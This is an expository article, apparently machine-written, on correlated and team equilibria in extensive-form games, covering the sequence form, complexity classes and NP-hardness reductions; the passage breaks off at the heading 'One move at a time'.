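# Correlated and Team Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games: Their Polytopes and the Difficulty of Computing Them

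## Sequential games, equilibria and two questions about computing them

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Many of these situations, such as poker hands, negotiations and multi-round auctions, unfold over time. The standard model for them is the extensive-form game, a tree of moves with payoffs at the ends of its branches. An equilibrium is a way of playing in which no player can gain by deviating alone, and a large part of algorithmic game theory is about how much computation it takes to find one.

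Players need not act independently. A trusted mediator may draw a joint plan at random and give each player private advice. If no player gains by disobeying, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Several players with identical interests may also agree on a joint random plan before the game and carry it out against an opponent, which leads to a team equilibrium. In games where all players move once, simultaneously, correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, in which players randomise independently. In games with a tree, Nash equilibria are easier to compute for some versions of the question.

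### Games as trees

Play starts at the root of the game tree. At every node before the end, either one player chooses a move or chance picks one with probabilities that everyone knows. Play ends at a leaf, which specifies a payoff for each player.

Hidden information makes these games difficult. In a simple poker game, chance deals player 1 a card, player 1 looks at it and bets or checks, and player 2 sees that action but not the card. Player 2 is then at one of several nodes, one for each possible card, and cannot tell which. A set of nodes that a player cannot tell apart in this way is called an information set. All its nodes must offer the same actions, since otherwise the available actions would reveal something about the card.

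A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they knew or did earlier. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition that any two nodes in the same information set must have the same sequence, which is the list of the player's own earlier information sets and the actions taken there.

A pure plan fixes one action at each of a player's information sets. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure plans. The player draws one plan before the game and follows it to the end. With a behavioural strategy, the player instead draws an action on reaching each information set, independently of all earlier draws.

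Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that these two ways of randomising are equally powerful under perfect recall. For every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that contributes the same probability to reaching each leaf, whatever the other players do, and vice versa. To convert a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, we consider, at each information set, only the booklets that allow play to reach it. Each action's probability is the fraction of these booklets' total probability that belongs to those choosing that action. This works because the player's own past is the same at every node of the set, so the same booklets allow play to reach each node.

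Without perfect recall, this equivalence fails. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. A mixed strategy can put probability 1/2 on "left, left" and 1/2 on "right, right". No behavioural strategy can do the same, because it draws the two choices independently. If it sometimes gives left twice and sometimes right twice, it must also sometimes give left and then right. Two teammates who cannot see each other's cards are in the same position when the team is treated as a single player, and much of the difficulty of team games comes from this.

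### Nash and correlated equilibrium

Equilibrium is easiest to define in a one-shot game, or normal-form game, where each player chooses one action at the same time as the others and a table lists the payoffs. A Nash equilibrium gives each player a mixed strategy, from which they draw an action independently of the others, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by switching strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

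Robert Aumann removed the independence in 1974. He supposed that players observe events outside the game, that their observations may be related, and that they let their actions depend on what they observe. His original paper had no explicit mediator, as Forges and Ray (2024) recount in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. The form now in general use resembles the definition in Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is a best response for each player when the others obey. Both forms allow the same distributions over outcomes.

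For two players, write p(a, b) for the probability that the mediator recommends a to player 1 and b to player 2, and u₁ for player 1's payoff. Then for every action a and every alternative a′, the distribution must satisfy

Σ_b p(a, b) · [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

with the matching inequalities for player 2. These are the incentive constraints. To see where they come from, put yourself in player 1's place after the mediator has recommended a. The chance that player 2 heard b is now p(a, b) divided by the total probability of a. Obeying must pay at least as much as a′ under that belief, and multiplying both sides by the total probability of a clears the fraction. What remains is linear in the unknowns p(a, b). A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the same inequalities and also factor as p(a, b) = x(a) · y(b). That product of unknowns destroys the linearity.

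Aumann also argued that such play should be expected even without a mediator. If the players share one prior probability distribution over everything uncertain, including each other's choices, and each always maximises expected payoff given what they know, then their actions follow a correlated equilibrium distribution. The proof is less than a dozen lines long and relies mostly on the common prior. Without that assumption, the argument supports only a weaker concept.

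The game of Chicken shows what correlation can buy. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can yield or dare. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver independently yields with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, yielding has an expected payoff of 6 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3 = 14/3 and daring has an expected payoff of 7 · 2/3 = 14/3, so neither driver has a reason to change. Each driver's expected payoff is about 4.67, and they crash with probability 1/9.

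A mediator can avoid the crash altogether. In Aumann's example, the mediator picks each of the other three cells with probability 1/3, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 5. No lottery over the Nash equilibria matches the combined payoff of 10, because the best of them, the mixed one, has a total of 28/3, or about 9.33.

One can do better still. Let a be the probability of (Yield, Yield), b of (Yield, Dare), c of (Dare, Yield) and d of (Dare, Dare). The four incentive constraints simplify to

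a ≤ 2b, a ≤ 2c, 2d ≤ c, 2d ≤ b.

Now suppose a = 1/2, b = c = 1/4 and d = 0. A driver advised to yield infers that the other is yielding with probability 2/3, so obeying and daring both give an expected payoff of 14/3, and the constraint holds with equality. A driver advised to dare knows that the other will yield, and obeys because daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Each driver's expected payoff is 6 · 1/2 + 2 · 1/4 + 7 · 1/4 = 5.25.

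That is the largest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium of this game. The total is 12a + 9b + 9c, which equals 9 + 3a − 9d because the probabilities add up to one. Adding a ≤ 2b to a ≤ 2c gives a ≤ b + c, so a is at most 1/2 and the total is at most 10.5.

### Polytopes, and when optimising over them is easy

The calculation for Chicken was a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The four probabilities add up to one, so the possible distributions form a tetrahedron. Each incentive constraint makes one flat cut through it. The remaining region is a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Equivalently, a polytope is the set of all weighted averages of a finite set of corners.

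The set of Nash equilibria has no such simple shape. In Chicken, it consists of three separate points in this solid. If a fair coin toss decides which driver dares, much as a traffic light would, the result is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers' actions are not independent.

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A short list of inequalities is therefore enough for fast optimisation, almost regardless of how many corners the region they describe has. For example, a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners but only 2n faces, and optimising over it is trivial.

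The ellipsoid method can handle a long list of inequalities without going through the whole list. It keeps an ellipsoid that surrounds the region of interest and tests the centre. If the centre violates an inequality, the method discards the half on the wrong side, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. It needs only a separation test, a routine that takes a point and either confirms that it lies in the polytope or returns an inequality that the point violates. The number of rounds depends on the number of variables and the size of the numbers involved, not on the number of inequalities.

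Conversely, a fast method for maximising every linear function over a polytope gives a fast separation test for it. So if optimising over a polytope is provably hard, it has no usable short list of inequalities and no fast separation test. Much of the later work on coordinated play in trees relies on this link between describing a polytope and optimising over it.

### Finding one, or finding a good one

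Two computational questions arise for any kind of equilibrium, and Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) treat both as central in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*. The find-one problem is to compute any equilibrium, and the threshold problem is to decide whether some equilibrium reaches a given total payoff. The threshold problem matters to a mediator who can choose among equilibria, since in Chicken one correlated equilibrium gives the drivers a total payoff of 10.5 and another only 9.

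Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, argue that the difficulty of computing an equilibrium matters when somebody has to compute it, as when the equilibrium describes an agreement among rational players or the advice of a third party. The difficulty may not matter when the equilibrium describes the resting state of a biological population, because nobody has to compute it. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, quote a blunter and stronger claim from Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." Jain's claim relies on worst cases, which real markets may or may not resemble. Still, an equilibrium that no feasible procedure can find is a poor prediction of what deliberating players will do.

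Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources they demand. Six of them come up again and again in this subject:

- **P**: problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time. This is the usual meaning of "easy".
- **NP**: yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- **PPAD**: search problems that always have a solution, for the same reason that a path with one end must have another end. Finding fixed points of continuous functions, to a given accuracy, belongs here.
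- **The existential theory of the reals (∃R)**: questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.
- **PSPACE**: problems that an algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- **EXPTIME**: problems that an algorithm solves in exponential time.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The main classes satisfy P ⊆ NP ⊆ ∃R ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME, and PPAD lies between the search versions of P and NP. P and EXPTIME differ, but no one has proved that any particular pair of neighbouring classes in the chain does. NP-hardness therefore shows only that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would give one for every problem in NP.

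### The picture for one-shot games

Both questions are easy for correlated equilibria of a one-shot game. The linear program has one unknown for each cell of the payoff table and one inequality for each player and pair of actions, so it is about as large as the game. Solving it with any objective gives one equilibrium, and maximising the total payoff gives the best. Gilboa and Zemel showed that several related questions are also easy, such as whether the correlated equilibrium is unique. The one exception they found is deciding whether some correlated equilibrium uses at most a given number of actions per player, which is NP-hard because a limit on the number of actions is not a linear constraint.

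For Nash equilibria, every problem on their list is NP-hard. The first, deciding whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a given payoff, is NP-complete with two players. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, later found a single construction that covers most of these cases and extends to the total payoff, even in symmetric two-player games. The construction is worth understanding because proofs of this type recur throughout the subject.

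Start from a logical formula with n variables, in the form of a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of certain literals be true. (A literal is a variable or its negation.) Both players may name a literal, a variable or a clause, or opt out. Naming literals that do not contradict each other pays 1 to each player, and a contradiction costs both of them 2. The other moves police this cooperation:

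- Naming a variable pays 2 against a literal of some other variable and 2 − n against one of its own. This comes to exactly 1 on average if the opponent plays that variable's literals with probability 1/n, and to more than 1 if the opponent neglects them. So both players must spread their literals evenly over all variables.
- Naming a clause pays 2 against a literal outside the clause and 2 − n against a literal inside it. If the players' literals leave a clause unsatisfied, naming that clause earns a sure 2 and the cooperation collapses.
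- Opting out pays 1 against anything except another opt-out, when both players get 0.

If some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, the two players can mix over its literals and earn 1 each. If none does, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to opt out and earn nothing. A program that could tell whether a game has a good equilibrium could therefore decide whether a given formula is satisfiable, which is the original NP-complete problem. With three or more players the threshold problem is ∃R-complete, a result that Cheval and colleagues credit to Bilò and Mavronicolas (2016). Even when its payoffs are whole numbers, a three-player game may have only irrational equilibria, so writing down a candidate answer is no longer straightforward.

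The right complexity class for finding any one Nash equilibrium is PPAD. The problem cannot be NP-complete in the ordinary sense, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved PPAD-completeness for four-player games, allowing exponentially small errors, and others soon extended the result to three players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, gave a full proof that the two-player problem is also PPAD-complete. Many people had expected it to be easier, since two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium.

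The proof represents numbers as probabilities in a mixed strategy and uses the equilibrium conditions to force arithmetic on them. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes every Nash equilibrium of the resulting game as a gate-by-gate simulation of a circuit. Finding an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than 1/n by deviating, is still PPAD-complete, where n is the number of actions. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls the search "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be", given that a solution always exists.

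In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium can be computed with a linear program. But in general one-shot games, Nash equilibria are much harder to compute than correlated equilibria, and the standard view became that correlated equilibria are the tractable kind.

### What a tree does to the table

"Polynomial time" in these results means polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden objected that the table has an entry for every combination of actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of players, and an algorithm may count as fast only because its input is enormous. In extensive-form games, the same problem arises with two players or even one.

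Suppose chance deals a player one of 20 cards, and the player looks at the card and chooses one of two actions. The game tree has 61 nodes, and the player has 20 information sets, one for each card. A pure plan must specify an action for every card, including the 19 that chance does not deal, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pure plans.

If we add a second player, who also gets one of 20 cards and chooses between two actions without seeing the first player's card or move, the tree grows to 2,801 nodes, which a laptop handles easily. The payoff table for pairs of plans has 2⁴⁰ cells, about 1.1 trillion. A linear program for correlated equilibrium in this table needs one unknown per cell and roughly 2.2 trillion incentive constraints. With 40 cards instead of 20, the tree has about 11,000 nodes and the table about 10²⁴ cells.

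By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can randomise separately at each information set without changing the probability of any outcome, whatever the other players do. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each therefore needs only 20 probabilities, rather than a distribution over about a million pure strategies. The sequence form, developed in the 1990s, builds on the same idea and describes a player's strategies as a polytope with a short list of inequalities. For two such players, according to the summary by Cheval and colleagues, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an optimal one is NP-complete, as in normal-form games.

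The theorem gives a mediator no such help, because it concerns one player's randomisation and not the links between two players' plans. Correlation makes the advice to player 1 depend on the advice to player 2, and splitting the draw into separate probabilities for each player would erase that dependence. Writing out the full table and solving the linear program works in principle, but it only places the threshold problem in EXPTIME, which is a very weak guarantee. An ellipsoid method with a separation test does not directly improve on this bound, since there are as many unknowns as constraints.

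Papadimitriou and Roughgarden gave fast algorithms for finding a correlated equilibrium in a wide range of compactly described games of what they called polynomial type, meaning that each player has a manageable number of strategies. They set aside games with exponentially many strategies per player, for which "radically different methods seem to be required". Eighteen years later, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) still lists as open the extensive-form case in which each player hears a whole plan before play begins. Most of the progress in between has come from letting the mediator reveal the advice move by move.

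## The 1990s: a short linear description for one player, and why it fails for a team

The sequence form lists only the moves a player makes on the way to a particular point in the tree, whereas a payoff table lists whole plans. Romanovsky (1962) published the idea in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, a three-page note in a Soviet journal, and other researchers arrived at it independently about thirty years later. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, then replaced pure plans with sequences, so that the size of the game's description grows linearly with the size of the tree. But Koller and Megiddo also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if a player can forget, and a team whose members know different things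 is equivalent to a single player who forgets.

### One number per sequence

By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall needs only one probability for each action. The trouble is that payoffs are not linear in these probabilities. Take an example that von Stengel uses in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*. Player 2 opens with a, b, c or d. After a, player 1 chooses L or R. After R, player 2 chooses p or q, and player 1, without seeing that choice, chooses U or V. The leaf at the end of a, R, p, U pays 10, so it adds

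10 · Y_a · X_R · Y_p · X_U

to the expected payoff, where X and Y are the two players' action probabilities. Even if we fix player 2's strategy, the product X_R · X_U remains.

The remedy is to make the product itself a variable. Let x_RU stand for X_R · X_U and y_ap for Y_a · Y_p. The term becomes 10 · x_RU · y_ap, which is linear in player 1's numbers when player 2's are fixed, and the other way round. Player 1 also has an information set that follows the openings b and c, with actions C and D. The new variables must be nonnegative and satisfy

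x_∅ = 1
x_L + x_R = x_∅
x_C + x_D = x_∅
x_RU + x_RV = x_R.

These are flow constraints. One unit of probability enters at the empty sequence ∅, and at each information set the amount that arrives splits among the actions. The set with L and R and the set with C and D both receive the full unit, because player 2's opening move determines which one is reached and player 1 needs a complete plan for each. So x_RU is only player 1's contribution to the probability that play goes through R and U, which also depends on the moves of player 2 and of chance.

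To play from such a list of numbers, player 1 chooses U at its information set with probability x_RU / x_R. If x_R is zero, any probability will do, since player 1 never gets there. This method requires perfect recall, which ensures that player 1 has made the same sequence of moves before every node in the information set, so the denominator is the same for all of them.

The description needs one number for each action plus one for the empty sequence, and one equation for each information set plus one more. The saving is small in von Stengel's example, where player 1 has eight pure plans and seven sequences. But for the player with 20 possible cards, who has over a million pure plans, 41 numbers and 21 equations describe every mixed strategy. With 40 cards, the description needs 81 numbers.

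### From a best response to a linear program

A short description of each player's strategies is not enough to solve a game, because each player's best strategy depends on the other's. Linear programming duality removes this obstacle in zero-sum games, as a small poker game shows.

Both players put 1 into the pot, and chance deals player 1 a high or a low card with equal probability. Player 1 looks at it and either checks or bets another 1. After a check, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 with a high card and loses 1 with a low card. After a bet, player 2, who has not seen the card, either folds and loses 1 or calls, in which case player 1 wins 2 with a high card and loses 2 with a low card.

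Suppose player 2 calls with probability y_call and folds with probability y_fold. Player 1's best response maximises a linear function subject to the flow constraints, so it is a linear program. Every such program has a dual, a minimisation problem with one variable for each constraint of the original and the same optimal value. In this game the dual variables have a plain meaning. The variable u_H is an upper bound on what player 1 can earn with the high card, weighted by the probability 1/2 of receiving it, and u_L is the same for the low card. The dual is to minimise u_H + u_L subject to

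u_H ≥ y_call + ½ y_fold (betting high)
u_H ≥ ½ (checking high)
u_L ≥ −y_call + ½ y_fold (betting low)
u_L ≥ −½ (checking low).

Player 2 wants to minimise player 1's best-response payoff. The dual is already a minimisation problem, and player 2's probabilities appear in it linearly. We can therefore treat those probabilities as variables, add the constraints y_call + y_fold = 1 and y ≥ 0, and minimise over them and the dual variables together.

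If player 2 calls with probability c, the smallest allowed total is 1 − c for c up to 2/3 and c/2 beyond that. The minimum is at c = 2/3, so the game is worth 1/3 to player 1. The dual of this combined program gives player 1's optimal strategy, which is to always bet the high card and to bluff with the low card one time in three.

In general, let E and e hold the coefficients of player 1's flow equations and F and f those of player 2's. Let A be the matrix with a row for each sequence of player 1 and a column for each sequence of player 2, in which each leaf contributes its payoff times the probability of the chance moves leading to it. The program is

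minimise eᵀu subject to Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0, Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

For the game in which each player receives one of 20 cards, the linear program has 62 variables and 62 constraints, not counting the sign conditions, while the payoff table has 1.1 trillion cells.

The linear program relies on the player being allowed to randomise. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, recount a result by Blair and colleagues that finding the pure plan with the best guaranteed payoff is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games with perfect recall. The linear program optimises over the whole polytope and may return a point in its interior, which doesn't help a player who must choose a pure plan, that is, a corner. Hansen and colleagues show that in games without chance moves, a single pass through the tree finds the best pure plan.

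### Two players whose interests are not opposed

In a general two-player game, player 2 has a separate payoff matrix B and no reason to minimise player 1's payoff. Each player's best response is still a linear program, and we can write both programs and both duals side by side. The remaining task is to state that x and y are optimal. Duality theory supplies a test: x is a best response exactly when

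xᵀ(Eᵀu − Ay) = 0

for some u that satisfies the dual constraints. No term in this sum can be negative, so every term must be zero. For each sequence, either player 1 gives it no weight or its dual constraint holds with equality, which means that the sequence belongs to some best response. The same condition holds for player 2 with B.

Linear constraints together with such either-or conditions form a linear complementarity problem. It is about as small as the zero-sum program, but the either-or conditions mean it is not a linear program. The 20-card game has 82 such conditions, and trying every combination would require solving 2⁸² linear programs.

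Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in 1996 that Lemke's algorithm, a pivoting method from the 1960s, finds one equilibrium. In the version that von Stengel describes, each player starts by responding to an arbitrary guess about the other. The algorithm changes the weight on these guesses step by step until it reaches zero, when the players are responding only to each other. Each step has a single successor, so the steps form a path without branches that ends at an equilibrium. The path can be exponentially long. This kind of argument puts the problem of finding one equilibrium in PPAD, and the problem is PPAD-hard even for one-shot games.

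### The clause game

In the next game, two players cooperate against no opponent, receive the same payoff, and each move at most once. Von Stengel and Forges used this game in 2008, and *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) presents it with small changes. The construction starts from a logical formula, given as a list of clauses.

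1. Chance draws one of the clauses, all equally likely.
2. Player 1 sees the clause and names one of its variables.
3. Player 2 hears the variable, but does not see the clause, and sets the variable to true or false.
4. Both players receive 1 if this value satisfies the clause and 0 if it does not.

A pure plan for player 2 sets a value for every variable that player 1 might name, so it is a truth assignment for the whole formula. If player 1 knows this assignment in advance and it satisfies the clause, player 1's best response is to name a variable that makes the clause true, and the pair wins. Otherwise, the pair loses whichever variable player 1 names. The pair's expected payoff is therefore the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies, and their maximum expected payoff is the largest share that any assignment satisfies. Randomizing jointly beforehand cannot raise this maximum, because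 the expected payoff of a random joint plan is an average of the payoffs of pure ones.

Consider the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". Whatever player 2 does, one of them fails:

| x | y | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | not x or not y |
| true | false | not x or y |
| false | true | x or not y |
| false | false | x or y |

The value of the game is 3/4. If player 2 could also see the clause, the pair would always win by setting x to the value that satisfies it. The value falls short of 1 because the pair must choose one value of x for several clauses.

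For a formula with n clauses of three literals each, the game tree has 10n + 1 nodes, so writing it down takes little time. The best joint plan wins with certainty if some assignment satisfies the formula, and with probability at most 1 − 1/n otherwise. An algorithm that computed the best joint plan in polynomial time would therefore also decide satisfiability in polynomial time, so computing that plan is NP-hard.

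Finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, for any fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable three-literal formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses. The value of the clause game is the largest share of clauses that an assignment can satisfy, so it is also NP-hard to guarantee the pair a fraction 7/8 + ε of their best payoff. When every clause has three different variables, 7/8 is the exact threshold, because a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

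Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, had already proved hardness with a related game in which neither player learns anything from the other. Chance draws a clause and one of its three literals. One player sees only the variable in that literal and chooses a truth value, while the other sees only the clause and picks a literal. They score if the chosen literal is the one that chance drew and the truth value makes it true. The problem is also in NP, because a joint plan is short and its payoff is easy to check, so it is NP-complete. It stays NP-complete even if each player's information always leaves at most three of chance's draws possible.

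Chance moves are essential to these cooperative games. Chu and Halpern note that without them, the players can search the leaves for the best payoff and agree to follow the path to it. But an opponent can take the place of chance. If an adversary picks the clause, the pair can guarantee a win exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, since any assignment that leaves a clause unsatisfied gives the adversary some chance of beating them. Koller and Megiddo had proved a hardness result of this kind in 1992, for a forgetful player facing an adversary in a game without chance moves.

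### A team is one player who forgets

The clause game becomes a game for Koller and Megiddo's forgetful player if one person plays both roles. This person reads the clause, names a variable, forgets the clause and then sets the variable. The tree, the payoffs and the available actions are unchanged. At the information set for x, the player cannot tell which clause led there, despite having known it one move earlier.

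Carminati and colleagues make the translation between a team and a single forgetful player precise. A team becomes a single player when all the teammates' information sets are assigned to one coordinator. A pure plan of the coordinator is a joint pure plan of the team. The coordinator's behavioural strategies correspond to teammates who randomise independently, and its mixed strategies correspond to teammates who draw a joint plan before play and then carry out their parts without communicating. In the other direction, a forgetful player becomes a team when each of the player's information sets is assigned to a different teammate and all teammates have the same payoff.

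Bridge fits this pattern because two partners have the same goal but different hands. So does one of Chu and Halpern's examples, in which pilots of one airline choose their routes separately and share the airline's payoff. Some designers introduce forgetting on purpose. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em used simplified models of the game in which the player forgets unimportant details. Forgetting these details left room for a finer model of the current situation.

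Kuhn's theorem therefore fails for a team, as it does for a player who forgets an earlier choice, and the resulting loss in payoff can be large. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets that choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot succeeds only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

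Suppose a goal is worth 1 and anything else 0. A shooter who uses one coin toss for both choices scores with probability 1/2 against any goalkeeper. With separate draws, the shooter can guarantee only 1/4, because two fair and independent choices disagree half the time. No Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists, because the shooter's best response to any goalkeeper strategy is to commit fully to one side, and the goalkeeper's best response is then to dive there. Later work on teams calls the solution a team maxmin equilibrium (TME) when members randomise independently, and a team maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor) when they may draw a joint plan.

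The sequence form fails for a related reason. If we write the flow constraints for the single player in the four-clause game as if that player remembered the clause, they allow x to be true after "x or y" and false after "not x or not y", because these are different sequences with separate numbers. The constraints don't require the same decision to serve both clauses, so the resulting linear program has value 1 for every formula, satisfiable or not.

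Adding the missing requirement makes the description either nonlinear or hard to compute. For behavioural strategies, the ratio between the number for "named x, set it true" and the number for "named x" must be the same for every clause. Equating these ratios means equating products of variables, so the constraints are no longer linear. For mixed strategies, the achievable vectors of leaf probabilities do form a polytope, whose corners come from the joint pure plans. But the team's payoff is a linear function on this polytope, and maximising it solves the clause game. Given a usable list of inequalities for the polytope, linear programming could do this in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time procedure can produce such a list from the tree unless P = NP.

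The translation is limited because a forgetful player may also be absentminded, passing through the same information set twice on one path without noticing, which teammates with perfect recall never do. An absentminded player can gain from randomising independently each time. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, a lone player makes three choices at a single information set, going left with probability p each time, and the expected payoff is −2p³ − (1 − p)³. The best p is √2 − 1, which is irrational. A linear program with rational data has a rational solution if it has any, so no such program could return this number.

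Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that any polynomial in the action probabilities is the expected payoff of some one-player game with imperfect recall. Finding the best behavioural strategy is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial. By reducing from Chu and Halpern's team problem, they also prove that the problem remains NP-hard without absentmindedness, even in trees of depth three with three actions at each information set. They report that deciding exactly whether some behavioural strategy reaches a given payoff is complete for the existential theory of the reals, and credit this result to work that began with *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020).

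### Hard to optimise, with or without correlation

Correlation is not the source of the clause game's hardness, because in any game with a common payoff the best joint pure plan is a Nash equilibrium. If one player changes strategy alone, the result is another joint plan, whose payoff cannot be higher. The best plan is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator recommends the same plan every time. No other correlated equilibrium has a higher payoff, because a lottery over joint plans yields only the average of their payoffs.

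In these games, deciding whether a given payoff can be reached is therefore the same problem for the team, the best Nash equilibrium and the best correlated equilibrium, and it is NP-complete. Chu and Halpern contrast this with Gilboa and Zemel's results for one-shot games given as payoff tables, where the problem is easy for correlated equilibria but hard for Nash equilibria.

The sequence form shows where the hardness enters. Both players in the clause game have perfect recall, so each has a short list of flow constraints, and their expected payoff is xᵀAy, as in the zero-sum game. The only change is that player 2 now maximises it too. For each fixed y, player 1's best payoff is the largest of several linear functions of y, so it is a convex, bowl-shaped function of y. The zero-sum program minimises this function, which is easy because every local minimum is global. The team must maximise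 it, and the maximum lies at a corner of player 2's polytope. There is one corner for each truth assignment, and a corner that is better than all its neighbours may still be far from the best.

Two clauses are enough to produce a Nash equilibrium that is worse than the best one. Suppose the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or y". Setting y to true satisfies both. Now suppose player 1 always names x, and player 2 would set x to true and y to false. They win half the time. Player 1 gains nothing by naming y, since player 2 would set it to false. Player 2 gains nothing by changing y, since player 1 never names it, and changing x only changes which clause is satisfied. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium with payoff 1/2, while the best one has payoff 1.

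An equilibrium of this kind is easy to find in every clause game. The players take turns switching to a best response whenever doing so raises their common payoff. Each switch wins at least one more clause, so with n clauses they stop after at most n switches. Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone.

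## 1974 to 2020: correlated equilibrium in sequential games, or who is told what and when

The two players in the clause game share one payoff, so a mediator doesn't need to persuade them to follow its advice. When players' interests differ, each needs an incentive to follow the advice, and that incentive depends on what the player knows when deciding. In a one-shot game, each player hears one recommended action and acts immediately. In a sequential game, the mediator can give players advice for the whole game before it starts, reveal it move by move, or ask players to commit to the advice before hearing it. Between 1974 and 2020, researchers defined five kinds of correlated equilibrium based on these choices.

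All five keep Aumann's mediator and the requirement that no player gains by disobeying alone. The mediator now draws a joint pure plan before play begins, independently of the chance moves.

### The whole plan at once

The most direct approach applies Aumann's definition of 1974 to the table whose rows and columns are pure plans. Before the first move, each player reads their own plan in full, including the actions at information sets that play may never reach. Write πᵢ for player i's recommended plan and π₋ᵢ for everybody else's. The distribution is a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) if, for every player i and every rule φ that replaces each plan with some other plan,

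E[uᵢ(φ(πᵢ), π₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)].

The rule may treat every recommended plan differently, and this makes the condition hard to satisfy. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges devised a small signalling game to show how hard, and Cheval and colleagues retell it as a job application. Chance makes an applicant strong or weak with equal probability. The applicant knows which, and sends either an eager or a generic cover letter. The company sees only the letter, then accepts or rejects. The letters cost nothing, so only the applicant's type and the decision affect the payoffs (the applicant's comes first):

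| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong applicant** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak applicant** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

The company wants to accept only strong applicants, but weak applicants gain the most from being accepted. Its average payoff is 5 if it accepts everyone and 6 if it rejects everyone.

In every NFCE of this game, the company rejects everybody. The company never obeys "accept both letters", because rejecting both gives it a higher payoff whatever the applicant does. It could therefore admit someone only under the plans "accept eager only" and "accept generic only". Suppose the applicant's plan is "eager if strong, generic if weak", and let p and q be the probabilities that the mediator pairs this plan with "accept eager only" and with "accept generic only". Obeying contributes 2p + 3q to the applicant's expected payoff. Sending the eager letter in both cases would contribute 5p,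 and sending the generic one in both cases 5q. Obedience therefore requires q ≥ p and p ≥ q, so p = q. Call this common value s, and let t be the corresponding value for the reverse plan, "generic if strong, eager if weak".

Now take the company's side. Let e be the probability that the mediator pairs "always eager" with "accept eager only", and g the probability that it pairs "always generic" with "accept generic only". Compared with rejecting everybody, the company obeys its two plans only if

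2s − 3t − e ≥ 0 and 2t − 3s − g ≥ 0.

Adding these gives −(s + t + e + g) ≥ 0, so all four probabilities are zero. In the two remaining combinations, the applicant always sends the letter that the company rejects. The probabilities of these combinations cannot exceed e and g respectively, or the applicant would switch letters, so they are zero too.

A weak applicant who has read the whole plan knows what a strong one would have sent, so weak applicants copy any letter that marks strong applicants.

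### One move at a time

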